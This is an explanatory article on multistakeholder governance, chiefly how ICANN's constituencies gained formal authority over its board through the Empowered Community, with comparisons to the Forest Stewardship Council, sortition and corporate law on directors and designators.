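# Multistakeholder governance of critical technology organizations: giving outside groups formal authority

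## Outside authority over an organization: terms and background

In multistakeholder governance, several kinds of interested groups run an organization together, typically business, civil society, technical experts and governments. A group with a defined role is called a constituency. Most organizations that deal with constituencies only ask for their views, but a few give them formal authority, meaning a power set out in law, a charter, bylaws or a contract that the organization has to obey. The fullest example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, and whose constituencies can jointly dismiss its board. Several proposals would give workers, users, civil society or the public comparable power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

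### Who normally controls an organization

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places a company's business under the direction of its board of directors unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter waives that requirement. A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class votes on removing them without cause. An outside body that holds such a class can therefore control board seats in a for-profit company while owning very little of it.

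Stockholders, even those who own a majority of the shares, may not manage a company themselves unless a statute or the company's charter specifically lets them. Lawyers call this principle director primacy. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which the court relied on it to rule against a majority owner who had tried to choose the company's officers directly.

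Directors are fiduciaries of the organization, even when an outside group chooses them. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines a fiduciary as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require directors to act in what they reasonably believe to be ICANN's best interests and bar them from acting as representatives of their employers or the body that nominated them. A constituency that fills a board seat can therefore choose someone who attends meetings, sees the papers and votes, but it cannot dictate how that person votes.

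Two documents contain most of these rules. The charter (also called the certificate or articles of incorporation) is the founding document filed with the state. The bylaws are subordinate to it and cover matters such as meetings, terms and committees. According to FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, a Delaware charter may limit the powers of both directors and stockholders if the limits do not conflict with state law. For an outside group, the amendment rules matter as much as the grant of power, because anyone who can amend the document alone can also revoke that power.

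Directors serve different interests depending on the type of organization. In an ordinary company, they may consider the interests of workers, customers or neighbors only where doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). A public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013, is still a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026) requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

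A Delaware ruling of August 2026 illustrates the difference. When the board of an ordinary company sells control of it, the *Revlon* doctrine obliges the directors to seek the highest price reasonably available. The Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such obligation because, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains, pursuing price alone is inconsistent with balancing. This gives the directors more discretion without giving any power to the people affected. Stockholders still elect the board, so a user whom the company harms has no vote on the directors, even though the directors consider that user's interests. The same section of the code also states that its public benefit provisions create no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

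A nonprofit has no stockholders, so someone else has to choose the board. Often the sitting directors choose their successors, in which case nobody outside the board can remove a director. Other nonprofits have members who elect directors. California law also allows a designator, a party that can appoint and remove directors but lacks a member's wider rights. ICANN has used a designator since 2016.

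### Degrees of outside influence

Outsiders can have at least six degrees of influence over an organization between being ignored and controlling it, and ICANN's bylaws include all of them.

1. Information. The group learns what the board plans or has done. ICANN must publish board resolutions by the end of the second business day after a meeting, apart from matters such as personnel and legal disputes.
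2. Consultation. The board hears the group's views and decides for itself. Before adopting a policy that substantially affects third parties, ICANN must give at least 21 days' notice and take comments, and afterwards it must publish its reasons. Four liaisons from governmental and technical bodies also attend board meetings and join the discussion, without a vote.
3. Nomination. The group proposes a candidate for the board. A Nominating Committee with delegates from across ICANN's constituencies proposes eight of the sixteen voting directors, and particular constituencies propose another seven.
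4. Appointment. The group's choice takes office without anyone else's consent. At ICANN this right belongs to the Empowered Community, the legal body through which five constituencies act together, and it covers every director except the president.
5. Veto. The group can stop a decision. The Empowered Community can reject a budget or an ordinary bylaw change, and the board cannot change the most important bylaws without its approval.
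6. Removal. The group can dismiss directors. The Empowered Community can remove one of its appointees without cause, or all of them at once.

Powers of appointment, veto and removal give outsiders formal authority in the full sense, because the board's objection no longer settles the matter. When the board only has to inform or consult outsiders, it can go ahead even if it disagrees with them. Consultation may be compulsory, and a board that skipped the 21 days' notice would break ICANN's bylaws, but the board still decides the result. Nomination gives outsiders formal authority in some cases. It is only a recommendation if the appointing party may turn a candidate down, but ICANN's bylaws oblige the Empowered Community to appoint the people whom the nominating bodies put forward, so those bodies decide who gets the seats.

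The order is only a rough guide to strength. Fifteen other directors can outvote a single appointed director on every question, but they cannot override an outside veto over the budget. However, a veto can only block decisions and cannot make a board act.

A small amendment that ICANN made in 2026 was subject to both kinds of influence. It concerned the Customer Standing Committee, which monitors how well ICANN's affiliate performs the technical work on domain names. All four of the committee's members must attend for a quorum, so one absence could stop a meeting, and a review recommended letting each member have an alternate. ICANN first put the text out for public comment. After considering the comments, the board could have adopted the text even if every commenter had opposed it. The board approved the text on 3 May, along with a change to the timing of another review, but it could not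 put the amendments into effect on its own. As staff explained at a public forum in June, which ICANN (2026) transcribed, the amendments would take effect only if at least three of the five constituencies in the Empowered Community supported them and no more than one objected, within 21 days. Two objections would have blocked an amendment even if the whole board supported it. The process was not contentious, and the ICANN Empowered Community's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified the approval on 3 July.

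### Why some technology prompts demands for outside control

A technology organization is critical when many people depend on it, leaving it is hard, and its errors spread widely. ICANN's work on the root zone fits this description closely. The domain name system translates memorable names into the numbers computers use to find each other, and the root zone is the master list of its top-level domains, such as .com and .org. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) quotes the National Research Council as saying that, for practical purposes, a top-level domain exists in the system if and only if the root zone file lists it. A mistake in the entry for .com could therefore disrupt access to every .com site.

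Leaving is possible in principle, since anyone can publish a rival root. But its names would work only for people whose networks had adopted it, and if two roots listed different operators for the same domain, one address could lead to different places depending on which root the user's network used. The list is valuable because everyone uses the same one, so users cannot put pressure on whoever maintains it by switching to another.

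For most products, the risk of losing customers gives a supplier's directors some reason to treat them well. People who cannot leave have reason to ask for a say in the organization's decisions instead, but ordinary corporate law gives them none. It leaves the choice of directors to stockholders or, in many nonprofits, to the existing directors. Government regulation is the usual remedy, but when the whole world shares a system, it raises the question of which government should regulate it.

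### ICANN's founding and the end of the US contract

The internet grew out of a network built by the Department of Defense, and in the early years of the domain name system the US government funded and operated many of the system's key parts, mainly through private contractors. In June 1998, as internet use spread far beyond universities and public agencies, the Commerce Department published a policy statement inviting internet stakeholders to form a private nonprofit corporation to take over the work (Federal Register 1998). The department wanted "a single organization that is representative of Internet users around the globe" to set overall policy. It asked for a board that would balance address registries, domain name businesses, engineers, internet service providers and users, and for restrictions on government officials serving as directors. The statement had no force of law. In response,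 the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which already looked after the internet's registers of names and numbers, submitted a proposal on behalf of ICANN, as Burr (1998) recorded for the Commerce Department that October.

ICANN has a narrow remit. It coordinates policy for generic domains such as .com, allocates blocks of internet addresses at the highest level, and keeps registries that technical standards need. Its bylaws bar it from regulating website content and state that no government has given it regulatory authority. It works largely through agreements with the businesses that run and sell domain names.

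The US government kept some authority over the new body, ICANN, through a series of agreements and, above all, a contract for the "IANA functions", the technical tasks of managing the root zone, the pool of addresses and the protocol registries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that held the contract, had to approve each change to the root zone but never refused one. NTIA did not control ICANN's policies. Internet users nonetheless regarded the contract as a "backstop", a sign that somebody could step in if ICANN became insolvent, failed at its job or fell under the influence of a single interest. The contract also had an expiry date, which gave the government a recurring chance to reconsider.

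On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to give up this role. It said that US involvement had been designed to be temporary and that ICANN had matured. It required the successor arrangement to have broad community support, keep the system secure and open, and serve the customers of the IANA functions. It also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organization.

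If the United States withdrew and no other government could take over, nobody outside ICANN would be able to overrule its board. Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, saw the problem at once. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quotes him writing that ICANN, like all organizations, wanted autonomy and that "countervailing forces in the Internet community will be needed to keep it in check." Robin Gross, a former chair of ICANN's noncommercial users' group, proposed an early solution in CircleID's *A Proposal for Creation of “Community Veto” Process* (February 2015). She called the community "presently unempowered" and suggested changing the bylaws so that ICANN's existing constituencies could overturn certain board decisions and recall directors.

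By then a working group drawn from those constituencies, known as CCWG-Accountability, was already meeting. eco's *CCWG-Accountability Delivers Report to Chartering Organizations* (2016) reports 28 members, 175 participants, more than 221 calls or meetings and over 13,900 emails between December 2014 and February 2016. The group's main difficulty was that California law and the existing bylaws gave ICANN's board final responsibility for the organization, so a community decision that the board disliked might have had no effect. CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) therefore recommended creating the Empowered Community to enforce community decisions even where the board objected. Its main legal power would be the right to appoint and remove directors.

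ICANN's board accepted the plan in March 2016, and NTIA approved it in June. Critics in Congress feared that foreign governments or the United Nations would gain influence over the internet. Four US states sued to stop the transition, but a federal court in Texas denied their request. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, as NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) confirmed, and the new bylaws took effect the same day.

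The main hope for such an arrangement is legitimacy, a justified claim to decide for other people. Under the 1998 policy statement, ICANN's board was expected to derive its legitimacy "from the participation of key stakeholders". One fear, also named in the statement, is capture, where a narrow interest gains control of the body that should keep it in check. The other is paralysis, where the organization cannot reach a necessary decision because too many parties must agree or too few take part.

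## Choosing the constituencies and dividing the seats

An organization that gives outsiders formal authority has to name the groups its decisions affect, decide who may speak for each group, choose how to select those people, and set the number of seats or votes each group gets. These steps depend on each other. For example, individual internet users could have a recognized constituency and a clean election but still lose every vote because they held only one of sixteen seats.

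The groups affected by a body that coordinates domain names include the registries that run domains such as .com, the registrars that sell names in them, managers of country domains, internet service providers, trademark owners, governments, and everyone who uses the internet. A registry is a company whose management can speak for it, but internet users have no common organization, and nobody keeps a list of them. Most of ICANN's trouble in dividing seats has concerned internet users.

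### ICANN's board, seat by seat

ICANN's bylaws specify who fills each of the board's sixteen voting seats. The Nominating Committee fills eight. Three supporting organizations nominate two directors each: the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), a body of the regional registries that distribute internet addresses; the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), whose members manage country domains such as .de; and the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which covers domains such as .com and includes both sellers of names and several groups of customers. The At-Large Community, ICANN's term for individual internet users, nominates one director. The president holds the last seat while in office.

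Other rules limit whom these bodies can choose. Elected politicians and government employees who work mainly on public policy cannot be directors. Each of five world regions should have at least one director and no more than five, not counting the president. Directors may serve no more than three consecutive three-year terms.

ICANN created the Nominating Committee in a 2002 reform. Its blueprint argued that the committee should choose more directors than the constituencies did, so that most of the board would not be "beholden to particular interests" (ICANN, 2002). Those constituencies nonetheless supply the committee's eighteen voting delegates. Seven come from the GNSO, one each for registries, registrars, large businesses, small businesses, internet service providers, intellectual property owners, and consumer and civil society groups. Five come from At-Large. The other six come from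 the ASO, the ccNSO, the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), two technical advisory committees, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Delegates are supposed to be neutral, and they cannot take the seats they are filling. The board appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote.

The selection is partly circular. The Nominating Committee picks three of the eighteen members of the ccNSO's council, and that council picks two directors and one of the committee's delegates.

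### The same groups as equals

The proportions change when constituencies act through the Empowered Community, whose five members each have an equal say. These members, which the bylaws call Decisional Participants, are the ASO, the ccNSO, the GNSO, the GAC and the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which acts for individual users.

| Group | Directors it nominates (of 16) | Nominating Committee votes (of 18) | Voices in the Empowered Community (of 5) |
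|---|---|---|---|
| Generic domains (GNSO) | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Country domains (ccNSO) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Addresses (ASO) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual users (At-Large) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Governments (GAC) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical bodies | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nominating Committee | 8 | – | – |
| President | 1 | – | – |

Individual users directly choose 6% of the board. They also have 28% of the votes on the Nominating Committee, which chooses half of the board, but their five delegates would need five allies even under simple majority voting. In the Empowered Community, they have one of five equal voices. Governments gain the most from this equal division because they nominate no voting director. The noncommercial groups inside the GNSO do worse. They have their own delegate on the Nominating Committee, but the GNSO has only one voice in the Empowered Community, so they must first win support within the GNSO.

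Giving each body equal power does not give people equal power. The ASO acts through the Number Resource Organization (NRO), in which the regional address registries cooperate. According to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, the NRO's chair can act in the Empowered Community only with the consensus of all five members of the NRO's executive council. Those five people therefore have as much power there as ALAC, which acts for every internet user in the world. The equal division matters when the community blocks a decision or removes someone, but not when it appoints directors, because it has to accept the nominees.

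### The public election of 2000

ICANN once let individual users elect board members directly. Its original design gave nine of the nineteen board seats to an at-large membership, nine to technical and commercial bodies and one to the president. In a draft that Harvard's Berkman Center replaced in March 1999, the at-large members represented all the interests that had no seat elsewhere. This made them the broadest constituency and the hardest to define.

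In November 1999 the board favored having users elect a council, which would choose the directors for these seats. Nongovernmental organizations attacked this plan at the next meeting, in Cairo in March 2000, and the board agreed to direct elections for five seats, one for each region, as the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* recounts. Four members of ICANN's initial, unelected board received extended terms instead of being replaced by elected directors.

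Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register for free. ICANN mailed each applicant a personal identification number, which they had to enter online to activate their membership. The board had wanted at least 5,000 members before it would hold an election, and staff expected 20,000 at most, but more than 158,000 people applied.

Publicity strongly influenced where registrants came from. In Germany, the magazine *Der Spiegel* in effect ran a voter registration drive. According to figures that the journalist Declan McCullagh (2000) circulated in May, Asia and the Pacific accounted for 1,832 of 16,919 applications, or 11%. When registration closed on 31 July, the region's share was 59%. The Carter Center attributed the surge to media campaigning in Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan, much of it apparently state-sponsored. It also reported a Japanese organization's finding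 that a corporation and some government agencies in Japan had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate.

Candidates could reach the ballot in two ways. A nominating committee named 18 people. Another 161 sought endorsements from members, and each needed the support of 2% of the active members in the region, or 20 people if that was more, from at least two countries. Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had a majority of first choices, the count eliminated the candidate in last place and transferred those votes until somebody did. ICANN (2000) published these results on 10 October:

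| Region | Applications | Eligible members | Votes cast | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
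| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

Turnout was 44.5%, which was high compared with the 13% to 18% that the company running the ballot usually saw in private elections. But fewer than half of the applicants had become eligible, and some people never managed to apply. The late surge from Asia overloaded ICANN's server, and staff refused to extend the deadline because that would have delayed the election. Letters with identification numbers got lost, especially where postal services were poor or unused to addresses in the Latin alphabet. ICANN's counts of the electorate also differed, with its *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) listing 76,183 people, which was 319 fewer than the results announcement.

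Regional seats gave votes very unequal weight. Africa's 130 voters and the 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific each elected one director, so an African vote counted about 136 times as much. Quaynor needed only 67 votes to win. The election's designers accepted this because a single worldwide ballot could have left Africa and Latin America without a director. They expected later elections for the other four at-large seats to be global, with every vote counting equally, but those elections never took place.

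Palfrey's *The End of the Experiment* (2004) is harsher. The voters made up less than 0.01% of the world's estimated 375 million internet users, and they elected only five of nineteen directors. Two of the five, Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn, were well-known critics of ICANN's management, so the process could evidently seat opponents, though it could not give them a majority. Palfrey called the result a "semidemocracy" and considered whether the board had meant only to placate its critics.

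The Carter Center judged the election seriously flawed but valid. It found that weaknesses in registration made it "virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list", but that the contest was largely open, competitive and transparent. The observer who wrote the assessment had also sat on the committee that designed the election, so his conclusion that it was valid deserves some caution, while his criticisms of registration are easier to believe.

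### Why ICANN dropped the elections

ICANN asked a committee under Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, to decide what should follow. In its final report, published in November 2001, the committee wanted to keep elections but change the electorate (ICANN 2001). It had found no affordable way to verify voters by email address and be even moderately confident of preventing fraud or national capture. It proposed giving the vote to individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee, because registrars already had records of them and they had a direct interest in ICANN's work. They would elect six of nineteen directors. The committee acknowledged that critics thought this electorate too narrow, though it might still number tens of millions. In a separate study, academics and civil society groups argued for an inclusive public membership with the power to elect some directors,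 according to an announcement by the Markle Foundation, which also paid for much of the election monitoring.

ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, rejected elections altogether in his *President's Report* (2002), calling voting by "a self-selected pool of unknown voters" fatally flawed. He argued that no worldwide register of voters existed, that ICANN was too short of money and staff to create one, and that issues unrelated to the stability of domain names might decide the result. The debate had also consumed a large share of ICANN's resources for three years without producing agreement. He thought governments, despite their differences, represented the public better, and he wanted them to nominate five of fifteen board members.

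The reform committee adopted his argument against elections but not his plan for governments. Its blueprint of June 2002 gave eight seats to the Nominating Committee, two to each of three supporting organizations and one to the president, so individual users would elect no directors. Quaynor, the director whom African users had elected, signed the blueprint along with three others. Almost all public comments opposed the change, according to Palfrey, and the five elected directors left office on 15 December 2002. The single At-Large seat on today's board was added later.

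Lynn's practical objections were well founded, since registration had failed in the ways he described. His complaint about self-selection is weaker, because people also choose whether to join a business constituency or a technical committee, and Lynn himself reported that most companies had stayed away from ICANN. The at-large electorate differed because it was open to anyone, so a national campaign could reshape it within weeks by signing up large numbers of voters. A closed constituency is protected from such campaigns, but whoever controls admission can keep people out.

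### Chambers with equal votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying timber and paper from responsibly managed forests, limits the effect of mass registration by fixing each interest's share of the vote in advance. Its members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the voting weight however many members it has. Members from richer countries (the "North") hold half of each chamber's weight, and members from poorer countries (the "South") hold the other half. A motion passes only if it wins more than half of the weighted vote in every chamber.

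Suppose that 400 members of the economic chamber vote on a stricter logging standard. Of the 300 from the North, 210 (70%) are in favor, and of the 100 from the South, 20 (20%) are. A simple count would give the motion a majority, with 230 of 400 votes (57.5%). But the North and South count equally, so the chamber's support is the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%, and the chamber rejects the motion. Even if 60% of the social chamber and 80% of the environmental chamber approve, bringing average support across the three chambers to about 62%, the motion fails.

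A company that persuaded a hundred friendly businesses to join could shift the economic chamber's position, but the other two chambers would keep their full weight and could still block it. A report for the Markle Foundation on reforming ICANN recommended a similar safeguard, "double majorities", which require a proposal to win two separate counts. ICANN's regional seats in 2000 gave some of the same protection, because the Asian surge could win only the one Asian seat.

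Even when chambers have equal weight, a group's influence depends on how the chambers were first divided. Indigenous organizations share the FSC's social chamber with trade unions and other social groups, and could argue that they need their own chamber. People who live near a certified forest but belong to no member organization have no vote, and neither do most buyers of certified paper. An environmental group with many supporters might object that a small economic chamber can defeat it. No neutral reason favors three chambers over four, and adding a fourth would reduce each existing chamber's share of the vote from a third to a quarter.

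### Delegates whom civil society chooses for itself

A simpler method is to reserve seats for civil society and let the organizations already active in the field choose who fills them. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does this on its board, where nongovernmental organizations from richer countries, those from poorer countries, and communities living with the diseases each have a voting seat. At ICANN, a constituency of noncommercial users selects the one Nominating Committee delegate for consumer and civil society groups.

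These delegates are self-appointed in the sense that the public they speak for has not authorized them. Choosing them this way takes few resources and usually yields people who know the subject and will keep attending, which matters in a technical field. Bildt's committee held events and invited comments for eight months but still found it "difficult to generate a very high degree of interest" in user representation.

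Anyone outside the network of established groups can claim to be unrepresented. An organization without money for travel or staff who work in English may never hear that a seat is open. Ordinary users who disagree with the delegate may have no way to remove that person. A single delegate also cannot vote for both consumer groups and civil liberties groups when they want different things.

Some organizations avoid an informal contest by naming the selectors in advance. German laws, for example, list the associations that may send members to broadcasting councils. This makes the process clearer but leaves out groups the legislature did not think of. ICANN's 2002 blueprint let the board initially appoint some of the delegates who would help choose its members. It would do so where no clearly defined constituency existed, after consulting bodies that could credibly speak for the people concerned.

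Workers are easier to identify as voters than the public is, because an employer already has a list of its employees. Under codetermination, those employees can elect directors.

### Selection by lottery

Sortition fills seats by lottery instead of by election or appointment by organized groups. Organizers typically invite a large random sample of people to volunteer. They then draw the panel from the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that its mix of age, sex, region and education resembles that of the population. Nobody campaigns for a seat, and a company or government that signs up thousands of supporters gains nothing unless the organizers happen to invite some of them.

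The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis partly worked around the lack of a global voter register, which Lynn raises as an objection. Its organizers drew locations around the world by a lottery weighted by population, had local organizations recruit candidates nearby, and drew the 100 members from those candidates. A proposed global citizens' assembly on AI could use the same method, though it gives local recruiters considerable influence over who enters the pool.

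Self-selection returns when invited people decide whether to take part. If organizers invite 10,000 people and 400 agree, the panel can match the census on age and education but still differ from the other 9,600 in its interest in the topic or trust in institutions. Few people who cannot leave jobs or children will join unless the organizers pay for their time and childcare.

A panel of 100 people chosen purely by lottery has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organizers can reserve places for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups deserve them. Because no constituency chose the members, people who think the panel ignored them have no representative to approach or vote out. A lottery suits a body that should resemble the public at large, but it works poorly for a body of negotiators, since registries or trade unions will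 want a spokesperson who can commit them to an agreement.

### Who chooses the constituencies

All of these methods begin with a decision about who the constituencies are, which the constituencies cannot make because they do not yet exist. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that Frederick Whelan's *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) helped to establish. A vote cannot settle who should have a vote, because someone must first decide who may take part in it, and putting that decision to a vote raises the same problem. The US Commerce Department gave ICANN a starting point in its 1998 policy statement, which named the interests that the board should balance.

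Later boundary decisions have also shifted power. The board decides which countries belong to which region. Bildt's committee wanted to split Asia and the Pacific into two regions, which alone would have doubled the number of directors that users there could elect.

According to a widely held principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The argument is that decision-makers have little reason to consider people who cannot influence them, so they are likely to give too little weight to harm those people suffer. The principle supports giving a say to people who have no stockholder vote and to people in other countries, whom a national government may overlook.

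The standard objection is that the principle includes nearly everyone. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) explains why. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who belongs to it, so the outcome cannot determine the membership beforehand. To be safe, the group would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and for most important questions that means almost the whole world. Goodin was willing to accept much of this conclusion. Lynn saw it as a reason to give up on the idea, and wrote in the ICANN report that those affected by ICANN's decisions include, at least abstractly, "every person and entity in the world".

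One option is to give people influence in proportion to their stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Someone whom a decision barely affects would then have very little weight, so including everyone would do less harm. This fits the intuition that a registry should have more say over its own contract than a casual user. But the principle is hard to apply because somebody has to measure the stakes. If the measure is money, the companies that the arrangement should restrain will get the most votes.

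Other theorists would include only the people whom an organization's rules bind. For ICANN, that would mean registries, registrars and people who register domain names, which is close to the electorate that Bildt's committee recommended. This list is short enough to verify, but it leaves out a patient who has never registered a domain and whose hospital's website stops working because of an error in the root zone.

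A more modest response is to let anyone comment or bring a complaint but reserve votes for groups with a large and lasting stake. This makes mistakes about which groups get votes less harmful, but a right to comment will not satisfy people who believe they deserve a vote.

An organization can also accept that its first list of constituencies will be somewhat arbitrary and make the list easy to revise. The 2002 blueprint encouraged new groups to organize as provisional constituencies within the GNSO, and the board could later give them votes if they represented a "meaningful, distinct, and interested segment" of the community. The Empowered Community is harder to enter, because ICANN's bylaws require both the board and the existing Empowered Community to approve a new Decisional Participant. Admitting one would reduce each existing participant's share of the decision from a fifth to a sixth.

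## The legal devices that make outside authority binding

Once an organization has chosen its constituencies, it still has to make their powers enforceable. Suppose ICANN's board had only passed a resolution in 2016 to obey its constituencies on the budget. The next board could have repealed it. If the board had ignored the resolution, the constituencies might have been unable to sue, because some of them were not legal entities. Even if a court had heard the case, it might have found that California law leaves the budget to the board.

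A binding power therefore needs a holder that courts recognize, a rule the board cannot change alone, and a remedy for when the board disobeys. The working group that designed ICANN's reform, CCWG-Accountability, had to supply all three, and it changed its mind twice about who the holder should be.

### Member or designator

The working group's first draft, in May 2015, proposed making ICANN's constituencies members of the corporation. The group's lawyers, Sidley Austin and Adler & Colvin, were still examining whether groups that were not legal persons could enforce their powers (*Legal Assessment*, 2015). Under the draft, some constituencies would have had to set up legal entities to take part, which ICANN later listed among the plan's "critical problems". The second draft replaced the separate members with a single member acting for all the constituencies. The final plan of February 2016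 made that body a designator instead of a member.

California law treats members and designators very differently:

| Power | Sole member | Sole designator |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove directors | By statute | By statute |
| Vote on bylaw changes | By statute | Only if the bylaws grant it |
| Inspect the accounts | By statute | Only if the bylaws grant it |
| Reject a budget | If the bylaws grant it, with direct enforcement | If the bylaws grant it, but the board's fiduciary duties may override the objection |
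| Dissolve the corporation | By statute | No |

The main advantage of a member over a designator was its power over the budget. California law puts a nonprofit's affairs under its board's direction but allows the bylaws to reserve some decisions for members. Caplin & Drysdale's *ARIN Comparison Table of Proposed ICANN Governance Models* (2015) lists the right to reject a budget among the strengths of the sole member model. The statute has no similar provision for designators. The *Summary Comparison of Enforcement Mechanisms* (2015), a legal analysis from that October, treats budgets under the designator model as a matter for the board's fiduciary responsibility. Slides from the working group's lawyers, *Key Characteristics Comparison*, describe a designator that could force the board to consult and trigger limits on a budget it opposed, unless the directors' duties required them to override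 those limits.

Some businesses wanted the stronger model. The i2Coalition's *Internet Governance Working Group Comments on ICANN CCWG Draft* called the sole member "the best way to properly empower the Community". ICANN's board said it was ready to share power but objected to the model's complexity and novelty. It proposed enforcing community decisions through arbitration, without a member.

CCWG-Accountability chose a designator over a member because of the statutory powers a member would hold. Its *Annex 01* (2016) explains that members of a California nonprofit cannot waive certain rights, including the right to dissolve the corporation. Commenters feared that no bylaw could adequately restrain a member from using these rights, in which case a coalition of constituencies might have been able to close ICANN, which coordinates the root zone. A designator cannot dissolve the corporation,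 and the working group's lawyers advised that the designator model would meet the community's requirements with little change to ICANN's corporate structure.

*Current Corporate Status of ICANN under California Law* (Adler & Colvin and Sidley Austin, 2015) concluded that ICANN's constituencies already had rights to select directors in line with those of designators. But a group that fills two seats can remove at most two directors. Putting every seat except the president's under one designator made it possible to dismiss all the other directors together.

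That designator, the Empowered Community, is an unincorporated nonprofit association whose only purpose is to use the powers that ICANN's articles and bylaws give it. It may not hold property or have employees, and its address is ICANN's head office. It does have legal personhood, and ICANN has promised not to dispute that in any proceeding between them.

ICANN's choice of a designator left some doubt about whether the community's budget veto is enforceable. Under ICANN's bylaws, a rejected budget is void, with no exception for fiduciary duty. If the directors insisted that their duties required them to spend the money anyway, a court might have to decide whether the bylaw or the statute that puts the board in charge prevails. The community's right to remove those directors is much more secure because it comes from that statute.

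### Bylaws the board cannot change alone

Outside groups can lose a power written into the bylaws if the bylaws are easy to amend. ICANN therefore has two classes of bylaws. A change to a Standard Bylaw needs approval from two-thirds of all directors (eleven of sixteen) and then takes effect unless the Empowered Community rejects it. A change to a Fundamental Bylaw needs approval from three-quarters of the directors (twelve) and takes effect only if the Empowered Community approves it.

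The difference matters most when the constituencies are busy or indifferent. If none of them petitions against a Standard Bylaw amendment, it takes effect on the thirtieth day after the board gives notice, but a Fundamental Bylaw amendment fails if they do nothing.

The Fundamental Bylaws include ICANN's mission, the composition of the board, the removal of directors, the Empowered Community's powers, and the Independent Review Process, in which arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. They also include the article on amendments. Otherwise, the board could use the easier amendment procedure to abolish the harder one and then remove the other protections.

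Much of what outsiders rely on remains in the Standard Bylaws, including the duties to publish board resolutions and to consult the public on policy. They also require "Specific Reviews", in which community teams periodically examine matters such as ICANN's accountability and security. In February 2026 ICANN (2026) invited comments on a Standard Bylaws amendment that would suspend the requirement to start these reviews while the community discussed their future. A board that wanted less scrutiny could propose the same amendment, and the constituencies would have to organize in time to stop it.

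The constituencies cannot propose amendments themselves. They can preserve the powers they won in 2016, but they need the board's cooperation to add another.

### The Empowered Community's nine powers

ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers* (2017) lists nine powers. The bylaws set out what each one does, and CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2016) explains how the designers expected the constituencies to use them.

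1. Appoint and remove individual directors, other than the president. Appointment is largely a formality, but the community can remove a director without giving a cause.
2. Recall the entire board. All the directors except the president lose their seats at once.
3. Reject budgets and plans. The power covers ICANN's annual budget, a separate budget for the IANA functions, and the five-year operating and strategic plans. If the community rejects the annual budget, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget that continues existing operations but cannot pay for the disputed activity. The separate IANA budget protects work on the root zone from a quarrel over ICANN's other spending.
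4. Reject changes to Standard Bylaws. The community can stop an amendment but cannot rewrite it. If the amendment came out of one constituency's formal policy process, the others cannot reject it without that constituency's support.
5. Approve changes to Fundamental Bylaws and the articles of incorporation, and the sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets. Without the community's approval, none of these can go ahead.
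6. Reject certain governance changes at Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), the affiliate that performs the technical work on domain names. This stops ICANN from weakening the safeguards by changing its affiliate's rules instead of its own.
7. Make the board reconsider its rejection of recommendations from reviews of that technical work. Such a review can begin a process for separating the work from PTI.
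8. Start a formal challenge. The community can ask the board to reconsider a decision, which does not bind the board to change it, or can begin mediation or an Independent Review Process.
9. Inspect records and demand an investigation. A single constituency can ask to see ICANN's accounting books and the minutes of the board and its committees. If three constituencies certify a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement, ICANN must hire an independent firm to investigate.

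The bylaws also count nine powers, but they list the right to enforce the others in court and deal with inspection and investigation elsewhere.

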